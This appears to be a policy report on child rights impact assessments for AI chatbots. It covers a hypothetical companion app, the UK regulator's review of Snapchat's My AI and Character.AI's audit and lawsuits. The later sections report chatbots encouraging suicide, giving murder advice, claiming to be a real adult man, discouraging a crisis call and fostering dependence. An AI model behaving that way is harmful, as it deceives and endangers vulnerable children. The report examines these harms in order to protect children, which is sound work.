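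The team first decides what to assess. The scope has to include the proposed ban as well as the app. If the team studies only the app as it stands, it won't record what teenagers would lose under a ban, and the ban will seem to have no downside.

The team also has to decide which children to include. Some companies told BSR that they had no users under 13 because their policies forbid it. Wren's figure of 200,000 is based on stated ages, so it misses the 11-year-old who claimed to be 20. It also misses children who have never opened the app. For example, if a boy tells his character that a classmate is cutting herself, Wren holds sensitive health information about a girl who has not consented.

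Next, the team collects usage figures by age, complaints, outside research and the views of people who work with teenagers. The team needs to restate the complaints in terms of rights because, as Erwin-Rose and her co-authors point out, nobody writes in to report that "a child's freedom of expression was impacted". A 14-year-old might write that her character was cold to her after an update and that she did not sleep. The team could restate this as "Unannounced changes to a character's behaviour may distress teenagers who rely on it and disturb their sleep, which affects their rights to health and to rest."

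### Rating the three impacts

Suppose the team finds three impacts worth rating. The first is emotional dependence, which affects the rights to development, health and rest. In a survey, 5 per cent of Wren's teenage users, or 10,000, say they have tried to cut down and failed. The second is loss of privacy. Wren holds the complete conversations of all 200,000 teenagers, and the security staff put the chance of a serious leak at 10 per cent a year, or 41 per cent over five years. The third is the loss of story mode if the ban goes ahead. A quarter of the teenagers, 50,000, use it regularly, and the rights to expression and to play protect that use.

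The four rating factors used here come from BSR's assessment of the Lantern Program, through which technology companies share warning signs of child sexual abuse online. Scope is the number of people affected, scale is the seriousness of the harm, and remediability is how far a remedy would return people to their earlier position. These three make up severity, which is always relative to the other impacts under review. Likelihood is the probability or frequency of the impact over the next five years. This illustration adds scores from 1 to 4, which are not UNICEF's scale. A team using UNICEF's workbook would record its ratings there.

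| Impact | Children affected | Scope | Scale | Difficulty of remedy | Severity (sum of the three) | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Loss of privacy | 200,000 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Loss of a creative outlet, if Wren bans minors | 50,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Dependence scores highest on scale because it can harm a teenager's sleep, friendships and schoolwork, and in the worst cases may put her life at risk. Privacy scores highest on difficulty of remedy because nobody can make a leaked conversation private again. Losing the creative outlet scores low on both because Wren could readmit the teenagers, and they can write stories elsewhere in the meantime.

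The order depends heavily on the method. If the team ranked the impacts by the number of children affected, dependence would come last. If it multiplied severity by likelihood, as corporate risk registers often do, dependence would come first with 36, the creative outlet second with 24 and privacy last with 22. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot do everything at once should begin with the most severe impacts and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. Privacy then comes first, and every month of delay adds to the archive. If the weight of scale is doubled, privacy still leads dependence, but only by 14 to 13.

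The choice of denominator also matters. Ten thousand dependent teenagers are 5 per cent of Wren's teenage users but only 1 per cent of all its users, a share that a manager might ignore. In the Lantern assessment, BSR noted that the scope of the impacts on children was small because they are a smaller group than adults, but that the harm to them could be more serious because they are more vulnerable.

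### What the teenagers add

Consultation should come before the final ratings, because the seriousness of a harm depends partly on what the people affected say about it. UNICEF's *Spotlight guidance on best practices for stakeholder engagement with children in D-CRIAs* sets out the steps and explains when a company should not approach children directly. Wren's team could reasonably ask teenagers about story mode but ask clinicians and youth workers about dependence, because interviewing a distressed 14-year-old about her attachment to a character could make things worse for her.

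Erwin-Rose and her co-authors add that a company that wants honest answers from a gay teenager may have to promise him that his parents will not see them.

Suppose the teenagers tell the team that they swap their stories with friends, and that some are writing in a second language for the first time. The scale of the creative loss rises from 2 to 3 and its severity from 6 to 7. It still ranks third, but a plan to abolish story mode becomes harder to defend. The teenagers also say that they usually come back because a character has messaged them, not because they wanted to talk, so the engineers can begin their work on dependence with those messages.

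### How the ranking changes the design

BSR's staff take criteria from the Danish Institute for Human Rights that set an order for dealing with impacts: avoid the harm, then reduce it, then restore what people have lost, then compensate them or provide another remedy. The ban avoids the harm completely, but only for teenagers who stay off the app.

Dependent teenagers have the strongest reason to come back with a false date of birth. If half of them did, Wren would have 5,000 dependent children on its adult version, where nothing protects them, and would have shut 50,000 children out of story mode.

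The alternative is a separate version for teenagers. It sends no messages in a character's voice, leaves memory off by default and deletes conversations after 30 days. Story mode stays, but its characters do not act as the user's friend or partner. If this version helps 60 per cent of the dependent teenagers, 4,000 remain dependent. A ban prevents more dependence only if the share who get back in is smaller than the 40 per cent whom the teenage version fails to help. On these figures 50 per cent get back in, so the teenage version does better on dependence and also keeps the stories.

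Effective age checks could change the answer. If only 10 per cent got back in, the ban would leave 1,000 children dependent instead of 4,000, and the company would have to weigh 3,000 serious harms against 50,000 milder ones. Because severity counts for more than numbers here, a ban could be the better choice, at least for the youngest. Wren would also need to know how many of the excluded teenagers had moved to a worse app, and to account for the privacy lost to the age checks.

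The rating makes deletion the first priority, ahead of the features in the newspaper article. If conversations are spread evenly through the year, a 30-day limit means storing about 8 per cent of a year's worth at any time. Deleting everything immediately would protect privacy better, but BSR's staff warn that a company with no data may be unable to identify victims or notice a dangerous trend. Keeping conversations for 30 days gives Wren's safety staff some time to act.

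Without a rating, the chief executive could choose only between a ban and the existing app with a warning. The assessment gave him a third option and the two figures he could use to check whether it was wrong.

### Publishing and reviewing

Wren should publish the ratings, the options it rejected and its reasons, along with a short version that a 13-year-old can follow. It can leave out the phrases that get past its self-harm filter, because publishing them would help people misuse the app. According to the Children's Rights Alliance's *CRIA Toolkit* (2024), written for Ireland, publishing an assessment can raise its standard. That is plausible, since a team that expects critics to read its work has a reason to check its estimates.

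The most useful sentence in the document is "10,000 teenagers have tried to cut down and failed." The company's lawyers would object to that figure in particular, because a claimant would quote it in court.

The final step is to check whether the company acted on the recommendations and whether they worked. For Wren, that could mean repeating the survey six months after the teenage version launches. If more than 5,000 teenagers still cannot cut down, the comparison with the ban no longer holds and the team has to redo it. A new voice feature, a switch to another supplier's language model or a sudden rise in younger users should also prompt a new review.

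### How often companies do this

Few technology companies have gone through these steps in public. Erwin-Rose and her colleagues searched in English for child rights impact assessments by companies with a stake in the digital environment and found four. Millicom published one in 2016, and Telia, Verizon and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, each have one from 2022. One is a full report and the others are summaries. The review adds four confidential assessments that BSR itself carried out, so the eight are neither a complete set nor a random sample. BSR also earns money from this work, so it has an interest in more of it being done.

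Three of the four publishers are telecommunications companies. UNICEF's tool for mobile operators helped, and some people BSR interviewed thought publishing was easier for these companies because they posed lower risks to children than social media companies did. Only Wikimedia consulted children directly, through interviews, focus groups and a survey. Consultants carried out seven of the eight assessments, and a consultant reviewed the findings of the eighth.

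The reviewers also interviewed 28 groups of companies, regulators, academics and campaigners. Companies gave several reasons for holding back:

- Publishing a risk, or a recommendation that they could not carry out, might expose them to liability or damage their reputation.
- New regulations already took up the staff time that a voluntary assessment would need.
- General guidance was hard to apply to a particular product.
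- They wanted to talk to children but did not know how to do it well, especially across many countries.

Many technology companies preferred to act on findings privately and avoid a public argument. The United States has not ratified the Convention, which also gives its companies less reason to use it as their framework.

Every company interviewed said it looked at risks to children in other ways, through everyday operations, safety reviews or legally required risk assessments. These reviews concentrate on sexual abuse material, grooming, bullying, privacy and harmful content. A team whose job is to reduce such harms would probably have found Wren's dependence problem but not asked about story mode. General human rights assessments also often overlook differences between children. Of 14 that the reviewers compared on this point, two distinguished between children of different ages.

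Later research has reached similar conclusions. UNICEF's *Corporate reporting on child rights in relation to the digital environment* examined 195 reports by 95 companies from 2022 to 2024 and found that only 27 per cent of the companies made meaningful disclosures on child rights. For *Child rights impact assessment* (2025), Livingstone and Pothong interviewed product designers and developers and found that companies used the method only in part. Good practice was most evident where data protection law required something similar, or where UNICEF and others had lobbied telecommunications companies.

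None of the four public assessments concerns a chatbot, and none comes from a large AI company. BSR's review lists Meta and Microsoft, which both run chatbots, only as publishers of general human rights assessments. Firmino also found no child rights impact assessment among companion apps in 2025. These findings do not extend to late 2026, so a large AI company may have published one since.

### Scotland and other governments

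Governments have more practice with these assessments. Wales carried out 14 in 2023, on subjects from air quality to housing. The Scottish government's template for public authorities and voluntary organisations covers children's wellbeing as well as their rights.

The Scottish example closest to technology is an assessment of the country's COVID-19 policies, published by Scotland's children's commissioner. The assessors acknowledged that lockdown may have increased children's screen time but, according to Erwin-Rose and her co-authors, did not ask what that meant for children's rights. More time online could have meant more contact with friends, less sleep or more exposure to strangers, and each would have called for a different response. Officials who write guidance on AI in schools could easily make the same omission by noting that pupils will use chatbots more often without asking what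 happens to a pupil's conversations, or to a pupil whose teacher wrongly accuses him of cheating.

Most government assessments cover public programmes and budgets, and few cover digital products in any detail. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has considered a tool for AI, and its committee on the rights of the child asked officials for a note on whether one would be feasible and timely.

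### Does the assessment become paperwork?

The usual criticism of impact assessments is that companies will fill in the forms and launch the product anyway. Some people told BSR's reviewers that they feared a "tick-box exercise" inside the compliance department, and others expected new regulation to produce checklists in place of thought about children's rights. Companies described a long and costly process that needed approval from senior executives, and said they did not plan to repeat it unless the business or product changed significantly. BSR's *Protecting Children in the Digital Environment* (2025) notes that companies often treat the work as "one-and-done". A chatbot can change substantially whenever its supplier updates the underlying model, so an assessment can go out of date within months.

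The criticism goes deeper if Wren earns more when teenagers stay longer. An honest assessment would then list its revenue among the causes, but the people who commission the assessment depend on that revenue. Some interviewees recognised that good practice may be incompatible with how a company makes its money.

Supporters accept much of this. Mukherjee and her co-authors say that the drawbacks show where governments or companies underfund the work or give it too little priority, and quote the European Commission's view that an impact assessment assists a decision but cannot replace political judgement. Defenders interviewed by BSR add that a company can combine legal compliance with a rights approach if it runs them as one process. The Children's Rights Alliance says that a lack of knowledge about children's rights is an obstacle that training or outside expertise can fix. BSR's interviews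 also suggest that an assessment leads to more action when the team that runs it has decision-making power, as legal and policy teams often do.

Incentives also help get companies to do assessments. UNICEF Innocenti's *Impact and Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that South Korea reduces fines by up to 30 per cent for organisations that complete a privacy assessment in advance. Partly as a result, these assessments have become standard practice among large digital companies there, although small firms still rarely do them unless required. The example provides little evidence of how well companies do them.

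The reply is convincing only if outsiders can read the assessment and somebody inside the company can delay the launch. If outsiders can't read it, they can't tell a good assessment from a bad one, and if nobody can delay the launch, the company may learn exactly what is wrong and still do nothing. Even if both conditions are met, the benefit to children remains uncertain, because BSR's reviewers studied documents and interviews and did not measure whether children were better off after an assessment. A regulator who made the assessments compulsory would be relying on a reasonable argument rather than demonstrated results.

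### Six questions for judging a product

Outsiders usually cannot see a company's internal assessment, but they can ask what a good one would have produced. Six questions drawn from these sources are the standard for judging each product below.

1. Did the company consider all of children's rights? The Committee makes the whole Convention the framework, while BSR found that companies concentrate on safety.
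2. Did it do so before launch? By the time Wren's team started work, the archive existed and 10,000 teenagers were already struggling to cut down.
3. Did it consult children? Article 12 gives them a say, and under the Guiding Principles companies should consult the people they may affect, or credible experts where that is impossible.
4. Did it publish the results? Both the Committee and the Guiding Principles call for disclosure, though they differ on how much.
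5. Did it choose the least restrictive measure that would work? This is the necessity test from General comment No. 25. BSR's reviewers found no guidance in existing tools on what to do when children's rights compete, so companies have had little help with it.
6. Can a child obtain a remedy? Access to remedy is one of the Danish Institute's criteria. BSR's staff add that it should stay open for a long time, because a child may understand what happened to her only when she is older.

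These six questions are this report's own selection, and no source lists them together. They leave out the quality of the severity ratings, the assessors' expertise and the monitoring after launch, which matter but are hard to check from outside. A company that assessed its chatbot thoroughly but published nothing will score much like one that did no assessment, so a "no" to the first three questions sometimes means only that the company has shown no evidence.

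## Snapchat's My AI: a regulator tests an impact assessment

A regulator can demand an assessment that a company would rather keep private. Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI in 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, then obtained five successive versions of Snap's risk assessment and compared them in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). All five were data protection impact assessments, which UK law required, but no UK law required Snap to assess children's rights as a whole.

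### The law behind the case

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Under Article 35, the company must describe how it will use the data, examine whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult the Commissioner before going ahead.

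The Age Appropriate Design Code, also called the Children's Code, applies this law to online services that under-18s are likely to use. The *Data Protection Act 2018* required the Commissioner to write the Code after consulting children and parents, and companies have had to follow it since September 2021. Its 15 standards include strong privacy settings by default, location tracking and profiling off by default, and no design tricks that push children to give up more data. The Code is not a separate law, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to prove that its use of children's data is fair and lawful, according to the official business guidance *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*.

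The first standard makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in design. The ICO's *Best interests of the child* takes this idea from Article 3 of the Convention and adds that a company's commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. It describes best interests as "whatever is best for that individual child" without saying who decides, a weakness the UN Committee tried to fix. The ICO asks companies to support children's health, development, friendships and play, but only through how they use personal data.

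The second standard is the impact assessment. In *Data protection impact assessments*, the ICO tells companies to finish the assessment before launch, early enough for it to change the design. They should check for harms such as grooming, lost sleep and compulsive use.

### The launch

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It dated its first impact assessment 24 February and released My AI three days later to subscribers of Snapchat+, its paid tier. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about a quarter of Snapchat+'s daily users in Britain that March, but more than a third of My AI's daily users before the general release. On 19 April Snap released the chatbot to every Snapchat user in the UK.

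Snap later told the ICO that each message went to OpenAI along with the user's earlier messages, an age band, Snap's instructions and, if the user had allowed location access, the user's city. Snap checked the replies against a list of banned terms. When a message suggested that the user might buy something, Snap also sent it to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement to include in the reply. My AI kept summaries of past conversations, a form of persistent memory. An internal document described it as an "AI best friend", so Snap had something close to a companion chatbot in mind.

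Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the general release. When the ICO asked to see the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". The ICO issued a formal legal demand in May, received complete copies on 5 June and opened its investigation on 23 June.

### What the first four versions left out

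On 6 October 2023 the Commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice. In *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), the ICO warned that Snap might have to stop offering My AI in the UK, where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users, until it produced an adequate assessment. The findings were provisional, and Snap responded to them in writing and at a hearing. On 22 November it also sent the ICO a fifth version of the assessment.

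| Required content | What the Commissioner provisionally found missing | What Snap added in the fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the processing | How Snap used conversations for advertising, how long it kept data, and whether sensitive data reached advertisers | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft did with a message, with retention periods and user numbers |
| Necessity and proportionality | How a chatbot differed from Snapchat's search function | A comparison with search services, including whether people would confide more in a chatbot |
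| Risks | Advertising to teenagers, sensitive data on a large scale, and teenagers' limited grasp of the technology | Seven general risks, and a separate analysis for ages 13 to 17 under each of the Code's 15 standards |
| Measures | Steps aimed at teenagers, and reasons for the claim that internal policies almost eliminated one of the risks | Measures for teenagers, reasons for each rating, and the alternatives that Snap rejected |

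At launch, Snap's impact assessment recorded risk ratings as single words in a table, without reasons. Snap noted that the risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, yet the two versions it completed before the two releases listed no measures specific to that age group. Three versions relied on a notice that told new users not to share confidential information. Snap then moved that warning to a support page without explaining why, despite evidence that users were telling My AI things such as their ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

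All four versions also rated the remaining risk to teenagers as high and marked it "accepted". A high rating would have required Snap to consult the Commissioner before launch, which it had not done. Snap replied that the entry was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had settled on "medium" at meetings just before the launch, but somebody recorded the result wrongly and nobody noticed in the next three versions. The Commissioner noted inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted it. The explanation cleared Snap of breaking Article 36, but it also means that the people approving the release did not read the line about children carefully.

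### What the fifth version added

For each of the seven risks, Snap now estimated the likelihood and severity, listed its measures and rated the risk that remained. For example, it thought teenagers would probably not understand how My AI used their data and rated that risk high, then lowered the rating to low after accounting for a simpler notice and other measures. It lowered its rating of the risk that My AI would show teenagers unsuitable content, including advertisements, from high to medium. The Commissioner checked that Snap had explained such ratings but described no independent test of them.

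Snap also described its measures for teenagers. It placed each user in an age band based on the lower of their stated age and the age Snap inferred, and instructed the model to answer accordingly on subjects such as alcohol. The notice advised teenagers to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer. Parents could see in Snap's Family Center whether their teenager was using My AI, and from early 2024 they could disable it. According to CNN's *Snapchat to let parents decide*, a teenager who then writes to My AI gets only a note that it has been disabled.

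### What the Commissioner decided

The decision of 21 May 2024 closed the case without a fine or an enforcement notice. The Commissioner found that Snap had a compliant assessment "as of 22 November 2023", nearly nine months after the first release, but did not find that the assessment in place at launch had been good enough. My AI stayed available in the UK throughout.

The Commissioner also declined to rule on most of what Snap was doing. Snap keeps written conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account, so for years it may hold things a 13-year-old told My AI in confidence. The Commissioner accepted that Snap had described this practice properly but did not decide whether it was lawful. He also took no position on Snap's view that people would be more guarded with My AI than with a search engine. That view is hard to reconcile with the idea of an AI best friend. A lawyer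 quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said the decision did not give My AI an unequivocal "all clear".

Stephen Almond, the ICO director who signed the decision, called the case a "warning shot for industry" in the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024). The case led Snap to produce a far better assessment, 47 days after the preliminary notice. But a competitor could also conclude that it can launch first, write a proper assessment when the regulator objects, and pay no fine.

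### How far a data protection assessment reaches

The process worked best on data handling. Snap had to state who received teenagers' messages and how long each company kept them, and to address the risks of profiling and advertising. Snap could also cite a contract that barred Microsoft from using My AI data to profile users.

Emotional dependence is a harder case. Snap listed the danger that teenagers would rely too much on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. The legal test is broad, because the ICO reads "rights and freedoms" as covering everything in the European Convention on Human Rights. But the risk has to arise from processing personal data, which a chatbot's memory plainly involves and its affectionate tone may not. None of the teenager-specific measures the Commissioner described would make My AI less like a friend.

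My AI's position in the app is another example. Snap called My AI "off by default" because it collected nothing until a user wrote to it, but non-paying users could not remove it from the top of their chat list. Snap treated this as a risk that people would wrongly think My AI was using their data. An assessment of the kind UNICEF recommends would also cover how always seeing an artificial friend listed above her real ones affects a 13-year-old.

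Expression and play received less attention. The European Convention protects expression but contains no right to play. The fifth version of Snap's impact assessment covered free speech, but the Commissioner did not say what Snap concluded. Snap also had My AI refuse to write essays, to prevent plagiarism and protect teenagers' research skills. That may be sensible, but it also means a 16-year-old can't get a model essay from My AI to learn from, which the Commissioner did not discuss.

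Under the Code, consulting children is a step in the assessment, and the ICO expects larger companies to do it in most cases. A company may skip it if it records why. Under Article 12 of the Convention, children have a right to be heard, whether or not the company would learn anything from them. The Commissioner never discussed whether Snap had consulted teenagers, even though his own office had to consult children to write the Code.

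People disagree about whether the ICO should go further. The ICO's *Age Appropriate Design Code of Practice* (2020) records that some online services and trade associations worried during the consultation that the regulator would stray beyond data protection. MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design*, which reports an audit of five AI tools used in education, argues instead that the duty to use data fairly should require companies to show that their designs support children's rights, as well as avoid harm. That reading fits the first standard well, but it would still give a data regulator little say over a chatbot's personality, which a wider assessment or a law about chatbots would handle better.

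### My AI and the Code since 2024

Teenagers can still use My AI. In June, Snap (2026) listed the parents' switch among its protections. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says the chatbot now uses Google's Gemini models as well as OpenAI's. The Code requires a new assessment for any significant change in how a service processes data, and sending teenagers' messages to a second AI company probably qualifies. SOMI, a Dutch campaign group that also organises legal claims, reported in *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend* in October 2026 that Snap still kept conversations until users deleted them and might use them to personalise advertising.

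In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) referred a complaint to the Justice Department about My AI's alleged harm to young users. According to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the investigation arose from a check on Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement. Snap responded that the FTC "lacks concrete evidence", Reuters reported in *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025).

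West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) summarises the allegations, which no court has tested. The state says that Snap released My AI to minors after only brief testing. The state cites newspaper tests in which the chatbot told a tester posing as a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and claimed to be a real 25-year-old man. It also alleges that My AI can use a child's location even when the child is in Ghost Mode, which hides a user's location from friends on Snapchat's map. Snap told the ICO that My AI receives the city or region of users who have granted the app location access. Both accounts could be true, and a child might well expect Ghost Mode to apply to a chatbot that presents itself as a friend.

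The Code has gained legal support, though its text has not changed. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act, services that children are likely to use must take children's needs into account when they design their data processing. The law firm CMS's guide *UK data protection* says these include children's lower awareness of risk and their different needs at different ages. 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law* warns that other parts of the Act could weaken the Code's safeguards, for example by allowing some new uses of data without a balancing test. As of June 2026, the legal news service Mondaq expected the Code to be revised later and reported that the ICO was preparing a separate statutory code on AI.

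Enforcement has become tougher. In February 2026 the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million over children's privacy and also fined the owner of the image site Imgur. The ICO now objects to services that rely mainly on users stating their own age. 5Rights Foundation, a charity whose founder campaigned for the Code in Parliament, still calls enforcement weak in *Five years of the Children's Code* and wants the Code written into primary legislation.

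### The six questions applied to My AI

1. **Were all rights considered?** No. Snap considered privacy in depth and safety and wellbeing in part, but the published record shows nothing on play or on a child's right to be heard.
2. **Before launch?** Only in form. Snap had an assessment three days before the first release, and the version that satisfied the regulator came almost nine months later.
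3. **With children consulted?** There is no evidence of it. A meeting note from March 2026, Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with Snap 24th March 2026* (2026), records that Snap set up a teenage advisory council in the United States in 2024 and extended it to Europe and Australia in 2025. The council came after My AI's launch, and the note describes its subject as digital life in general.
4. **With results published?** Not by Snap, which first declined to show the assessment even to the ICO. The public has the regulator's account, in which the ICO blacked out the number of teenage users and left the percentages. The Code calls publication good practice and does not require it.
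5. **With the least restrictive measure chosen?** Partly. Snap adjusted the answers for teenagers instead of banning them, and in the fifth version it recorded the alternatives it had rejected. But it used one age band for everyone from 13 to 17, and a parent can switch My AI off for a 17-year-old as easily as for a 13-year-old.
6. **With a remedy open to the child?** For data, yes: a teenager can delete what My AI holds and complain to the ICO. A teenager who followed harmful advice from the chatbot got nothing from this case, because the Commissioner was examining the assessment and not what My AI had said to anyone.

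## Character.AI: a child rights audit and the end of open-ended chat for under-18s

Snap kept teenagers on My AI and adjusted the chatbot's answers. Character.AI, an American company whose main product is companion chatbots, went further and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. This is the closest real case to the ban that Wren's chief executive proposed. Three months earlier, researchers had assessed the service against the Convention and pointed out that excluding children would have drawbacks.

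### How the service works

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Users can talk by text or voice to more than 10 million characters that other users have created. A user creates a character by writing a name, a description and a greeting, and the company's language model plays the part. The characters include anime heroes, a piece of cheese, therapists and trip planners.

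Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, report that Character.AI called itself an "AI entertainment company" and had over 20 million monthly users. Its minimum age was 13, or 16 in Europe, but it hosted characters from preschool programmes such as Dora and Cocomelon. It also sent users emails from new characters to draw them into more chats. Shazeer put average use at about two hours a day, while a later company figure was 75 minutes.

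### The audit

In August 2025, the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation published *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025), which examined five AI tools that British children use for learning. One of them, Character.AI, is not an educational product, but the company listed education among its goals, and pupils used it for creative writing, language practice and conversations with historical figures.

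The team worked from outside the company. They walked through each product as a user would, compared the marketing with what they saw, and read the privacy policies and terms of service. They also ran Ghostery, a browser tool that shows which trackers a website loads. They did these checks in December 2024 and February 2025 and repeated them in August 2025. Sixteen experts advised them, including teachers, privacy engineers and data protection officers.

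In March 2025 the team held a workshop on AI in education with people aged 14 to 21 from a 5Rights youth network. The participants thought first of homework and of teachers accusing them of cheating, so the audit contains little about what young people thought of Character.AI.

| Article of the Convention | Rating for Character.AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, best interests | Not realised | The company gave no evidence of weighing children's interests before harm occurred |
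| 16, privacy | Not realised | Tracking went beyond the privacy policy, and children had no setting to refuse commercial use of their data |
| 19, protection from violence and abuse | Not realised | A character told a reporter posing as a child how to commit murder, and a community feature let children meet strangers |
| 24, health | Not realised | Some characters encouraged suicide or unhealthy eating, and the design fostered dependence |
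| 32 and 36, exploitation | Not realised | Tracking and human-like prompts to keep talking served the company's commercial interests |
| 40 and 41, remedies | Not realised | Children had no mechanism for reporting a problem and getting help |
| 2, non-discrimination | Mixed | Children with mental health problems faced greater risks, and the company's policies seemed to consider only age |
| 6, life and development | Mixed | Characters helped some pupils cope with stress but gave others dangerous advice |
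| 13, expression | Mixed | Children told stories and built characters, but safety failures could get in the way |
| 17, information | Mixed | Characters helped with history and literature but confused fictional people with real authors |
| 23, disability | Mixed | Role-play with book characters may help some children, but the company's policies did not address their needs |
| 28 and 29, education | Mixed | Evidence of learning was mostly anecdotal |
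| 31, play | Mixed | The service offered rich role-play but did not encourage children to take breaks |
| 5, 12 and 14: evolving capacities, a say, freedom of thought | Unclear | The team found too little evidence |

The team also rated freedom of association (Article 15) as mixed and knowledge of rights (Article 42) as not realised. Character.AI did not clearly support any of the rights, whereas Grammarly, a writing assistant, clearly supported freedom of expression.

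The evidence is stronger for some ratings than for others. The privacy findings came from the team's own tests, though Ghostery works in a browser and cannot easily monitor activity inside a phone app. Much of the evidence on health and safety came from lawsuits, newspaper investigations and users' reviews, so it shows that these harms could happen but not how often they did.

The same team also checked Character.AI against the UK's Children's Code. They judged that the service failed ten of the fifteen standards and met only the one on parental controls, with four uncertain. One of the ten failures concerns connected toys, which is hard to interpret because Character.AI is not a toy. Atabey and colleagues call their results indicative.

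They also warned that excluding children from the platform could restrict their freedom of expression. They cited paragraph 59 of General comment No. 25, which requires any such limit to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The warning is more credible because the same researchers had just given the service seven failing grades.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

By then the company was facing a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia of Florida, sued that October. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Garcia also sued the two founders and Google, which had paid about $3 billion in August 2024 to license the company's technology and had rehired both men.

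Garcia argued that the chatbots' exchanges with her son amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the platform caused his breakdown and death. Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that her complaint alleged a manipulative, human-like chatbot had reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

Blake and colleagues note that Setzer was role-playing with a *Game of Thrones* character, and playing a character himself, when the conversations turned deeply personal. He had not gone looking for a therapist, so a rule that allowed fantasy and blocked counselling might not have covered his conversations.

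Other families sued too. In one case, a character allegedly suggested to a 17-year-old that he kill his parents because they had limited his screen time. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled several of these lawsuits in 2026. Jones writes that the Garcia case ended in settlement and dismissal in October. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death, so the case did not establish what a chatbot company owes a child who uses its product.

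### What the company changed

From 25 November 2025, thirteen months after Garcia sued, users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with characters. They kept some access to the service, and the company said it was building a new way for them to make videos, stories and streams with characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company's claim that the changes were in many respects "more conservative than our peers". In 2026 the company added measures to refer users to support if they express thoughts of self-harm, to monitor conversations more closely and to let users block one another.

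The restriction works only if the company knows who is under 18. In April 2025 the company relied entirely on the age users gave at sign-up, and Blake and colleagues found that a child could easily register with a false age. In October 2026, nearly a year after the restriction began, state attorneys general told a court that any sale of the company would have to address age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That suggests the states did not consider the problem solved. None of the research discussed here measured how many teenagers still reach the adult version.

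### The case for keeping under-18s out

The fullest argument for excluding under-18s is Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025). The American nonprofit, which reviews media and technology for families, worked with clinicians from a mental health lab at Stanford. Its testers opened accounts modelled on teenagers and adults and tried to elicit sexual misconduct, violence, manipulation, hate, misinformation, and encouragement of drug use or self-harm.

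The protections the company added for teenagers after the lawsuits worked some of the time. Characters refused many sexual prompts from teenage accounts, but some testers who switched to voice mode found no sign of the protections. One character was willing to engage in sexual behaviour with a user who had clearly said she was 14. Common Sense Media gave the service its worst overall rating, "Unacceptable", and recommended that nobody under 18 use it.

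That recommendation would stand even if the company closed the voice loophole. Common Sense Media accepts that some characters helped users by encouraging creativity, giving advice on friendship and providing a place to talk without judgement, but it argues that nobody can separate these benefits from the harms. A character will discuss almost anything and take almost any role, so whether a conversation helps depends on what the user wants from it, how attached she becomes and how well she is that week. Teenagers are less able than adults to manage this because they test limits more and act more on impulse. The characters also did not reliably encourage or disagree with users at the right times.

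The company needed users to keep coming back, which made matters worse. A teenager who wanted someone to listen could instead use an ordinary AI assistant, which Common Sense Media considers less risky but not safe.

Soon after Garcia sued, Harrison Dupré and colleagues at the news site Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. Some claimed expertise in suicide prevention but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. One responded as if offended when a reporter wanted to seek human help, and discouraged calling a crisis line.

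Because the testers set out to provoke bad behaviour, their results show what the product can do but not what a typical 15-year-old would encounter in a month. The company may also have fixed some faults after April 2025. But frequency matters less when the possible harm is a child's death, and a fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 would still reach many children on a service this size.

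### What young users did there

Blake, Carter and Velloso spent eight months observing Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat platform, which had more than 500,000 members. They then analysed 4,172 profiles in which users introduced themselves, along with 148 posts by users who said they were under 18, collected between December 2024 and March 2025. They grouped the posts into themes by hand.

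Half of the profiles (2,088) listed an age between 13 and 17. That was about three-quarters of the profiles that listed an age, since 1,362 listed none. Twenty-two users said they were under 13.

Of the 2,110 teenagers who said they were under 18, 59 per cent had created at least one character. Many built a whole story around a character. A 14-year-old who loved theatre created a troupe of travelling actors, and another teenager drafted a plot that grew into three books. Some said the service had improved their writing. Most moved between characters as their moods and favourite programmes changed, and did not describe a single artificial best friend.

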